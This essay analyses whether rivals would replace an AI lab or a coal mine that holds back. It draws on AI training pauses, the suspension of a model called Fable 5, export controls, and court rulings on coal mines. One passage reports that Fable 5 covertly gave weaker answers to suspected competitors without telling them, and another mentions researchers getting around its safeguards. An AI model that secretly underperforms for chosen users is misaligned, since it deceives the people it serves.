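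He also said that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and had held back general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Smaller research projects continued during the pretraining delay. He wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that their company's pause in September had done real harm to its competitive position, and asked for shared standards so that cautious labs would not be at a disadvantage.

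These sacrifices are evidence against the idea that the companies use replacement only as an excuse. But they may be smaller than they look, because a company that can't serve more customers loses less by waiting. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

Rules for everyone may also benefit the leading companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that the leading labs' calls for safety could preserve their position by letting them write the standards for everyone else. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals and added that they didn't explain who would control the regulators. Lawyers have warned that an agreement among the big labs to slow down could break American competition law, because competitors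 would be jointly restricting output. Amodei suggested an exemption for safety work, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, thought it unnecessary.

A developer can gain from unrestricted development if it expects to win the race, or from strict common rules if it is already ahead and can afford the legal costs. Knowing that a company has a motive therefore doesn't show in which direction its claim is wrong.

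Companies also talk to investors about replacement, but in rather different terms. In April 2023, a month after *Core views*, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors in a pitch that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone else to catch up. A business whose rivals can't catch up is hard to replace. Both claims could be true, since a few leading labs could leave newcomers behind while staying close to one another, which is roughly the industry Amodei described in 2026. In that case, only a few companies could replace a lab that held back, so an agreement among them looks more feasible than "others will do it" suggests.

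### Strategy or sincere belief?

A company overstates strategically when it claims a higher replacement rate than it believes. Its leaders can also come to believe an inflated rate sincerely, by scrutinising evidence against continuing more closely than evidence in favour. The public statement is the same in both cases, but the cases differ in what people say privately, whether they accept losses when their argument implies they should, and whether they change their minds when the facts change.

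Kwon's letter on SB 1047 looks the most like lobbying. It came late in the legislative fight, included no estimate, and warned of departures from California that would have been largely pointless, because the bill also covered out-of-state companies. Altman quickly backed down from his threat over the EU, which suggests that it was at least partly a bargaining position. Neither the letter nor the retreat shows that Kwon or Altman disbelieved his own claim.

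The evidence of sincerity is stronger for Anthropic's founding argument. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and he says the company would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic also accepted a real constraint in 2023 when it promised to pause. Critics can reply that it dropped the promise as its models became more valuable, as motivated reasoning would predict, though an honest company would also have dropped it if its rivals had come closer than it expected.

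Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a frank essay about his decision to join Anthropic in late 2025. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic might play an important part in such a catastrophe. He argued that taking the job could still be right, even for someone unsure that the company does more good than harm, though he granted that the ethics get complicated. These admissions suggest that he was not using replacement as a cover story.

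Some readers found the defence weak. One objected that Carlsmith had skipped the obvious alternative of opposing the company from outside by working for an international treaty to restrain every lab. Another criticism was that he had said too little about how people worried about AI keep arriving at the same justification for joining the companies they worry about. A defender answered that he had weighed the same objections differently.

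Justifications can converge without anyone being dishonest. People who think AI is coming regardless are much more likely to join or found a lab than people who think a lab's absence would slow it down, and those who change their minds can resign, as some employees had by September 2026. Most people at the labs would then sincerely believe that rivals would replace them, even if informed outsiders were evenly split. Interviews with cement industry staff found that European plant managers were less worried than their lobbyists, but similar interviews would be a poorer check on AI companies, because nobody became a kiln manager over their views on leakage.

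An essay calling for restraint can also help its author's business. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day Amodei's November essay came out, after investors noticed his remark that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Customers may also take a warning that AI is becoming powerful enough to need a speed limit as a sign that the product works. The warning would have had the same effect on the market even if Amodei was sincere.

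## What happens when an AI developer holds back?

Nobody has measured a replacement rate for an AI developer that held back. The best evidence comes from June 2026, when a US government order took Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, off the market for 19 days. In the records a researcher could collect, most of the model's users switched to an older Anthropic model. The evidence from training pauses, refused contracts and export controls is weaker.

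### How quickly rivals catch up

People who expect a high replacement rate can point to how quickly rivals match a leading model. The research organisation Epoch AI uses an index of many test scores to compare closed models, which run only on servers their developers control, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153 five months earlier. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

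Some other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest. The lag has varied over time. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to reproduce GPT-4's abilities but only four months to follow o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

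A lag in months can also understate the best model's lead. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, matched a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had already scored 60 on the same index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51.

People also don't necessarily use a model just because it matches the leader's scores. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that followed o1. "No one" is surely too strong. They contrast R1 with two open models from the summer of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which they think can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

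### Why a short lag doesn't mean full replacement

Suppose a lab could release a model on 1 January and its rivals would match it on 1 May, but the lab withholds the model for a year. If the rivals keep to their schedule, they offer an equivalent for eight of the twelve months, replacing about 67% of what the lab withheld. But they might take longer without the lab's model to learn from, or they might hurry to win its customers.

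| What rivals do | They match the model on | Months they cover | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose the help of the leader's example | 1 September | 4 | 33% |
| Carry on as planned | 1 May | 8 | 67% |
| Hurry to win customers | 1 March | 10 | 83% |

An observer who only sees the leader release in January and the rivals follow in May can't tell which row would apply. The length of the delay also matters. If a lab delays a January release by three months, rivals that need until May replace none of the withheld output.

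There is some evidence that leading developers help their followers. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 showed competitors that reasoning models worked, although OpenAI kept its methods secret. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Followers can also train their models on the leader's answers, a practice called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

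The o1 example is weaker than it looks, because four months is a short time to start and finish such a project. DeepSeek may already have been working on reasoning models, in which case o1 encouraged that work but wasn't necessary for it. Anthropic does seem to believe that its releases help rivals. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, a newsletter article, Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker answers when someone seemed to be using it to develop a competing model, and didn't tell the user. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and kept the restriction but made it visible.

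### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using it after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. The suspension is less like a voluntary pause because Anthropic didn't choose to hold back, but it works fairly well as an experiment because customers didn't choose when it happened.

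Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, using the changes they submitted to software projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can label each change with the model that helped write it. Fable 5's share of these programmers' labelled changes was 82% while it was available, fewer than 1% during the suspension, and only 27% after it came back. During the suspension, about 75% of the labelled changes listed Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic still offered.

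So most of the replacement in these records came from Anthropic itself. A lab that withholds only its newest model can keep many customers on the previous one, and rivals gain less than they would if the lab shut down.

The programmers also seem to have lost little. They submitted about five changes a day before, during and after the suspension of Fable 5. Hua compared them with 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 throughout, and found that access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. The acceptance rate is limited evidence about quality, because projects accepted more than 90% of changes anyway and, in a sample, the programmers themselves approved 95% of them.

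The study can't show how many people moved to a rival. If a programmer used OpenAI's coding tool for some work, that work would have had no Claude label, and the total number of changes would have stayed the same. The study also covers ordinary coding, for which an older model may be good enough. Someone planning a difficult cyberattack might have had much more reason to look for another model as capable as Fable 5.

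### Did Anthropic's customers go elsewhere?

The Chinese developer Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 went offline, Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* adds that Moonshot, also Chinese, released a coding model on the same day, and that Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher the following Monday. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and no company can train a model that large in a day. Zhipu would have released it anyway, and at most brought the launch forward. The rise in its share price reflected investors' forecast that Zhipu would gain customers.

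Payment records show little sign that customers left Anthropic. Ramp, which processes business payments, tracks how many American businesses pay each developer. According to its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), the share paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, while the share paying OpenAI fell 0.1 points to 39.5%. These figures still count businesses that cut their spending on Claude, however, and spending does seem to have suffered. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that the suspension was the main reason Anthropic's revenue growth weakened in June, before it rebounded.

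Some of that money may have gone to OpenAI. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on one payment company's card data, found that Anthropic retook the lead from OpenAI in July. The two companies' combined share of spending was about 98% in both June and July. This is consistent with customers moving some spending to OpenAI in June and back in July, but two monthly figures can't establish that the suspension was the cause.

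Open models also gained ground. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs a service that passes requests from applications to AI models. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open models processed 29% of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in June, up from 11% in April, but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Part of that growth may predate the suspension. Ramp found that 93% of the businesses using platforms that offer many open and Chinese models also paid Anthropic, so most were adding a supplier rather than replacing one.

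OpenAI, the rival best placed to gain, faced restrictions too. Kundu (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, reports that the company limited its new model to a small group of customers in late June at the government's request. A lab that held back while its rivals did not might therefore lose more customers than the suspension suggests.

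Fable 5 never regained its early popularity. In its first month back, it accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for 25% of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending there. The suspension may have sent some users to competitors, but Fable 5 also cost about twice as much as Sol, and Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use it. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) thinks competition from Sol forced Anthropic to abandon its plan to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions.

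For dangerous uses, the evidence varies by capability. Anthropic tested the technique that had alarmed the government and found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write code to exploit one of them. If that is right, attackers could already get everything the technique gave them from other models, and the suspension removed none of that risk. But Anthropic wanted the suspension lifted, and it tested only one technique. It also says that Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. Epoch AI's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities is a better guide to how soon open models might match Mythos 5.

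### Pauses in training

Voluntary pauses are closer to the situation the companies describe when they claim rivals would replace them. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026 and paused again in September. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. For several weeks, Anthropic stopped using some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises.

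These cases show little about whether rivals would replace a developer that holds back, because customers didn't lose any product they were using. OpenAI kept selling its existing models, and customers could not switch away from a model that was never released. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by only 0.34 percentage points in August. Even a large rise would have been hard to attribute to a pause that would mainly delay later models.

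Rivals released new models soon afterwards. Anthropic brought out Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, and Google's four releases followed in the autumn. Developers spend months preparing a model, so these companies had almost certainly started before OpenAI stopped. A rival's decision to enlarge a training run or move a launch forward after the pause would be much better evidence of replacement, but outsiders can't usually see such decisions.

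Altman and Brockman complained that the September pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position. This implies that rivals gained from it, but neither man gave a figure. Anthropic delayed pretraining after OpenAI's pause, so at least one rival did not respond by training as fast as it could.

### Refused contracts

Replacement is easier to see when a single customer has money for a particular job. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, including Palantir. Others eventually replaced Google almost completely, although the change of supplier may have delayed the work or made it worse. Google's example might also have made other engineers less willing to do such work, but we can't tell that from whether one programme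 survived.

In a 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon classified the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A competitor could replace Anthropic's other defence sales without agreeing to the two uses it refused. A count of contracts could therefore suggest full replacement even when a company's refusal had prevented something.

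### Italy's ban and routine withdrawals

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe. In one paper, they found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that disguise their location. Hua summarises their later paper as finding no change in the overall output of experienced programmers.

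This resembles leakage from a regional carbon price. Italians could still reach ChatGPT through a foreign connection, so they could get around the ban without switching to a rival product. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if OpenAI withdrew a model everywhere, especially now that programmers have far more good alternatives than they did in 2023.

Companies also withdraw models routinely. *When the Model Retires* (2026) describes how Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. Every application that relied on one had to switch to another model. Researchers could count how many switched to a rival's, but that count would probably understate how many would do so if a developer held back, because a company that retires a model normally offers its customers a newer one.

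### Chips for China

Nvidia had a financial interest in predicting that export controls would hand the Chinese market to Chinese suppliers, but several years of data are now available to check the forecast. Nvidia's sales in China did collapse, and in October 2025 Huang said its share of the market there had fallen to zero. The American controls were only part of the reason, because the Chinese authorities had reportedly told companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips.

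Chinese factories had trouble replacing Nvidia's chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If Chinese companies would otherwise have bought a million Nvidia chips, Huawei's entire output would have replaced at most 20% of them. Kessler was defending his own policy, so he had a reason to give a low number, and his figure leaves out other Chinese suppliers. But if it is roughly right, the controls probably shrank the Chinese market, and Nvidia's lost market share overstates how much of its lost sales rivals replaced.

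Comparing the computing power used to train each country's models provides a rough check that doesn't rely on either side. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, released five months earlier, is about 11 times as high, though it calls that estimate speculative. The gap is consistent with a continuing chip shortage in China, but Chinese labs also have less money and may need less computing power because they can learn from American models.

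Arbel and Tokson point out that a few companies have led in the most advanced chip-making machines for decades because their industrial capacity and know-how are hard to copy. Knowledge about how to build models spreads much faster. The controls may therefore have withheld a great many chips without delaying Chinese models nearly as much. Predicting full replacement within a few years looks too pessimistic for chips, but it may be closer to the truth for the models that the controls were partly meant to slow down.

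### When others copy the restraint

Holding back can also lead others to hold back, which would make the replacement rate negative. Suppose a lab withholds a model that 100 companies would have used, and a rival follows its example by withholding one that 30 other companies would have used. The replacement rate would then be −30%. The Tokyo carbon market had a similar effect, as firms also cut emissions at buildings it didn't cover.

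Safety policies are the most plausible example. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind published a comparable framework in May 2024. Anthropic may have influenced them, but governments and researchers were asking all the labs for such policies at the time. Inferring that influence from the order of publication would repeat the mistake of inferring a replacement rate from how long rivals take to match a developer.

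One developer's restraint can also lead governments to restrict others. The Decoder traces the restrictions on GPT-5.6 to April 2026, when Anthropic released a powerful model called Mythos to only a few partners and emphasised its cyber risks. Officials gave such models more attention, then forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Altman told staff that OpenAI would have preferred a different arrangement. If this account is right, Anthropic's caution in April helped to slow OpenAI in June.

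Companies may also copy each other when they weaken their safety commitments. OpenAI's clause about loosening safeguards came ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. The timing doesn't prove influence either, but when one lab loosens its rules, the others have another reason to doubt that holding back will achieve anything.

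## How should an interested replacement claim be corrected for?

Anyone deciding whether a company should hold back needs to know how much harm that would prevent:

share of harm avoided = 1 − (replacement rate × harm ratio)

For carbon, the product in brackets is the leakage rate. The formula also works for a coal mine or an AI model, as long as harm rises in proportion to output.

If the replacements are as harmful as the original, holding back avoids 5% of the harm when the replacement rate is 95%. When the rate is 60%, it avoids 40%, eight times as much. If the replacements are 1.5 times as harmful, holding back increases harm by 42.5% at the 95% rate and reduces it by 10% at the 60% rate. In that case, holding back reduces harm only if the replacement rate is below 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 67%.

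| Replacement rate | Harm avoided at a harm ratio of 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 95% | 52.5% | 5% | −42.5% |

The company that wants to carry on usually supplies both the replacement rate and the harm ratio. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made claims about both on behalf of his country's coal mines. The Conversation's *Why the drug dealer's defence doesn't work for exporting coal* quotes him arguing that other countries would replace Australian resources with "less clean" ones, which would raise global emissions.

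Because the formula multiplies the replacement rate by the harm ratio, modest exaggerations in each combine into a large one. If the true replacement rate is 70% and the true harm ratio is 1.1, holding back avoids 23% of the harm. A company that claims 90% and 1.3 makes holding back appear to increase the harm by 17%.

### How much to discount the speaker

How much to discount the claim depends on how likely the speaker would have been to make it if it were false. Suppose 100 companies are each thinking of holding back, and rivals would replace nearly all the output of 50 of them. If companies with an interest in the answer claim near-total replacement 90% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is false, 45 companies make the claim correctly and 35 make it wrongly. Since 45 of the 80 claims are right, hearing one should raise a listener's belief from 50% to only about 56%.

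A speaker with less at stake might make the claim only 20% of the time when it is false. Then 45 make it correctly and 10 wrongly, and the listener's belief should rise to about 82%. In general:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of hearing it if true ÷ chance of hearing it if false)

The last term is about 1.3 for the interested speaker and 4.5 for the other.

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has counted how often companies claim that rivals would replace them when rivals would not. The result also depends on the listener's starting point. A listener who began at 20% would reach only 24% after hearing the interested speaker.

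If a company would make the claim whether or not it was true, hearing it should leave the listener's belief at 50%. A motive to make a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, so belief should not fall below 50%. Belief should fall when an interested company doesn't make the claim. In the first example, 20 companies keep quiet, and rivals would replace only 5 of them, so silence should lower the listener's belief to 25%. Admissions against a company's interest, such as Amodei's that being ahead speeds up the whole field, deserve more weight for the same reason.

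Hearing the claim from several companies adds less evidence than it seems to. If two interested companies had reached their views independently, belief in the claim would rise to about 62%. But members of a trade association often quote the same study and want the same exemption, so the second company's claim may add almost none.

The claimed harm ratio should be discounted separately. If near-total replacement means 95% and the alternative is 60%, a listener who thinks near-total replacement is 56% likely should expect holding back to avoid about 20% of the harm when the harm ratio is 1. At a harm ratio of 1.5, the same listener should expect holding back to increase the harm by about 20%. Only someone who thought near-total replacement less than 19% likely would then expect holding back to reduce harm. A regulator who doubts the replacement claim but believes the company's claim that its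 rivals are dirtier or more reckless could still reach the wrong answer.

### Courts that asked for evidence

This discount applies to a speaker's word, not to evidence that other people can check. In three coal mine cases, judges refused to accept a replacement claim without such evidence.

In 2010 the US Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for mining, published its final study of four leases that would extend the lives of two Wyoming mines. Together the mines produced about 230 million tons of coal a year, a fifth of the national total. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases would not reduce the country's emissions, because other mines would supply the same amount. It also expected the replacement coal to cost more and do more environmental damage. Two environmental groups sued. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management*, the appeal court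 (Briscoe, 2017) found that the bureau had no evidence for this "perfect substitution". The bureau had not examined how fast other mines could produce coal or how much more that coal would cost.

Briscoe also held that the assumption contradicted basic economics. If replacement coal costs more, power companies will burn less of it. The bureau had relied on a government energy forecast that contained a scenario in which coal was 52% more expensive in 2030 and Americans used 16% less of it.

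Those two figures allow a rough estimate of what the bureau left out, because they imply that coal use falls by about 3% when the price rises by 10%. If we assume that losing the two mines would have raised the average price by 10%, Americans would have used about 36 million fewer tons of coal a year. That is about 15% of the mines' output, so the replacement rate would have been about 85%. The court estimated that burning the leased coal would emit about 382 million tons of CO2 a year, and 15% of that is nearly 60 million tons. The actual saving would be smaller, because gas plants would generate some of the missing electricity.

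The ruling was the first major federal appeals court decision to address the substitution theory directly, according to E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review*. Its practical effect was limited because the court told the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place, and companies were already mining under three of them. Briscoe also did not require the bureau to use an economic model, although one was available.

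Gerarden, Reeder and Stock (2020), in *Federal Coal Program Reform, the Clean Power Plan*, modelled adding a carbon surcharge to the royalties on federal coal and found that it would cut emissions. It would not cut them if other coal replaced federal coal perfectly. Their result concerns all federal coal, however, and doesn't give a replacement rate for two mines.

### The Whitehaven mine

In 2022 the British government approved a mine near Whitehaven, in north-west England, that would produce coking coal for steelmaking. The developer, West Cumbria Mining, argued that its coal would be cheaper for European steelworks than American coal, so an equal amount of American coal would stay in the ground.

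The energy economist Michael Grubb, a witness for a local campaign group, calculated that the mine would raise global emissions unless about 99% of its coal displaced American coal. Holgate (2024), the judge who heard the challenge to the approval in *FoE v SoS Levelling Up, Housing & Communities & others*, noted that the company's own later figures, which took account of emissions from American mines, still gave a break-even rate of 91.5%. By the formula above, that corresponds to a harm ratio of about 1.09.

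Small shortfalls in replacement mattered because burning the coal would release so much CO2. Friends of the Earth, one of the groups that brought the challenge, put these emissions at 194 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Cornerstone Barristers' *Cumbria Coal Mine Permission Quashed on Four Grounds* describes Grubb's finding that a net increase of 1% from burning the coal would double the company's estimate of the mine's emissions after mitigation. At 90% replacement, according to the law firm Beale & Co, the extra emissions would be more than 11 times that estimate.

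The company's own evidence did not support a rate that high. An expert report it submitted in 2020 stated that American mines would have no other market for the coal, but at the public inquiry a year later, the company's environmental consultant accepted that this report was out of date. The company relied instead on the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which wrote that Asian demand for this type of American coal was growing. The company had also suggested that it could sell its own coal in Asia if European demand disappeared. American mines could presumably do the same.

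Holgate quashed the permission. He ruled that a developer relying on a replacement effect must produce the evidence for it rather than leave the public to work it out. He also found that the government had never decided whether replacement would be near perfect, although the company's case depended on it.

The planning inspector had reasoned that the mine was too small to affect the price of coal or the demand for steel. This sounds sensible, but a tiny change in a huge market can be large compared with one mine. When a mine closes or never opens, the price rises slightly until other producers have supplied more and buyers have used less, so that the two changes together make up the loss. Thus:

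replacement rate = producers' response ÷ (producers' response + buyers' response)

Say a market uses 1,000 million tonnes of coal a year and a mine would have supplied 3 million of them. If a 1% price rise leads other producers to supply 1.5% more and buyers to use 0.3% less, those two changes together close a gap of 18 million tonnes. Closing the 3 million tonne gap left by the mine therefore takes a price rise of only about 0.17%, which nobody would notice. Other producers supply an extra 2.5 million tonnes and buyers use 0.5 million less, so the replacement rate is 83%, whatever the size of the mine.

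These responses are invented, and steelmakers' real response to the price of coal may be smaller. If buyers used only 0.1% less coal, replacement would be about 94%, which would be enough for the Whitehaven mine on the company's figures but not on Grubb's.

### The Rocky Hill mine

Gloucester Resources wanted to mine 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years at Rocky Hill, in the Australian state of New South Wales. One of its experts, Dr Fisher, predicted that without Australian coal, investment would flow to mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He argued that this could increase emissions because Australian mines have some of the highest environmental standards in the world.

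Preston (2019), chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, found both claims unproven in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* because no one had shown how prices, demand and rival sources of coal would determine the amount replaced. He added that developing countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines. He cited a Dutch appeal court that had rejected its government's warning about carbon leakage in 2018, also for lack of proof.

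But Preston's ruling doesn't show that replacement would have been low. He accepted, as both experts on coal demand did, that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for coking coal. This undercuts the prediction that mining would move to dirtier countries, but it also suggests that other Australian mines might have replaced much of Rocky Hill's output. The harm ratio would then be close to 1, and refusing the mine might have avoided little harm.

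Preston also argued that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine elsewhere might cause the same impact. This argument doesn't depend on the replacement rate. It is about responsibility, so someone who cares only about total emissions could reject it, at least if the other mine were certain to open. Preston would have refused the mine for its effects on the landscape and the local community alone, so the outcome didn't depend on the climate argument.

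### Checks outside the courtroom

A court can insist on evidence because a mine needs permission to open. Developers in fields such as AI rarely need permission, but companies, investors and regulators can still make replacement claims easier to check.

An AI developer could publish a conditional forecast before it decides whether to withhold a model. It might write that if it withholds the model for six months, there is an 80% chance that a rival will offer an equivalent within three. It would have to define "equivalent" in advance. The main drawback is that the forecast can be tested only if the developer does withhold the model. Similarly, nobody has been able to test the Boston Consulting Group's forecast for cement, because cement makers kept their free allowances. Forecasts about short or partial withdrawals are easier to test. The 19-day suspension of Fable 5 would have been a good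 occasion for one, though it can't show what would happen if a model were unavailable for a year.

Independent estimates help if the people making them have their own data. An outsider often can't estimate the replacement rate itself but can calculate the break-even rate, as Grubb did, and check whether any of the company's evidence comes close to it. Independence is also a matter of degree. Grubb appeared for opponents of the mine, and Vivid Economics worked for a government but took some of its data from trade associations. For AI, a reviewer would need to know the developer's lead and its rivals' plans, and no single company can supply both.

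A regulator can also grant a concession for a fixed period and require new evidence before renewing it. OpenAI's clause about loosening safeguards after a rival's release could work this way, with the looser rules lapsing after 90 days unless OpenAI showed that the rival's model was still available and still unprotected. However, lobbyists can campaign for an extension before the expiry date. The Commission has already proposed four more years of free allowances for sectors under the EU's border charge. An expiry date can't undo permanent harm from actions such as burning coal or publishing a model that anyone can download.

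Later audits can compare what a company claimed with what happened, but they will not deter exaggeration unless the penalty is large. If a false claim earns a company €10 million and an auditor has a one-in-five chance of proving it false, the fine has to exceed €50 million. But fining every company whose forecast turned out wrong would also punish honest mistakes, and companies would respond by making vaguer forecasts. It would be better to punish companies for hiding contrary evidence, such as an internal estimate well below the published one. An auditor who can read internal documents could find that evidence even when nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

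British regulators have adopted part of this approach for oil and gas. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains that developers must estimate emissions assuming customers will burn everything a field produces, and compare the result with a scenario in which the project does not go ahead. They may also submit a scenario in which customers don't burn it all. The government published the guidance in June 2025, after a court decision that, according to Climate Case Chart's *Greenpeace UK and Uplift v Secretary of State*, quashed the approvals of the Rosebank and Jackdaw fields. Both developers have since made new submissions.

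### Discounting too far

A sceptical listener can also discount the claim too much. If the true replacement rate is 95% and the harm ratio is 1.5, a regulator who assumes a rate of 60% will expect a ban to cut harm by 10%, but the ban will increase harm by 42.5%.

Some replacement claims are true no matter who makes them. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) gives the example of bitcoin, whose software fixes the rate at which new coins appear. If one country bans mining, miners elsewhere earn the coins instead, so the replacement rate for coins is 100%. A mining company has an interest in saying this, but it is right. The ban's effect on emissions then depends on how much electricity the other miners use and how it is generated.

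Judges have also accepted replacement arguments when the evidence supported them. Holgate discusses an Irish case about a cheese factory that would use 450 million litres of milk a year, about 4.5% of the country's supply. Opponents wanted the cows' emissions to count against the factory. The planning authority had found that the milk would come from existing sources and that farmers would produce it anyway, and Ireland's Supreme Court upheld the decision. In the Whitehaven case, by contrast, the government had made no finding that the American coal would inevitably stay in the ground.

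However, a developer that bears the burden of proof may be unable to show that rivals would replace it even when they would, because the rivals have the evidence. If the regulator then assumes a replacement rate of zero, it will overestimate what a refusal achieves. Where evidence is limited, the regulator could calculate the result for a range of replacement rates and harm ratios and see whether the decision changes.

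Opponents of a project have interests too. A campaign group may claim that replacement would be low whatever the facts, so its claim should be discounted in the same way. WildEarth Guardians told the Bureau of Land Management that other mines would struggle to replace the Wyoming coal at the same price, but it offered no factual support either.
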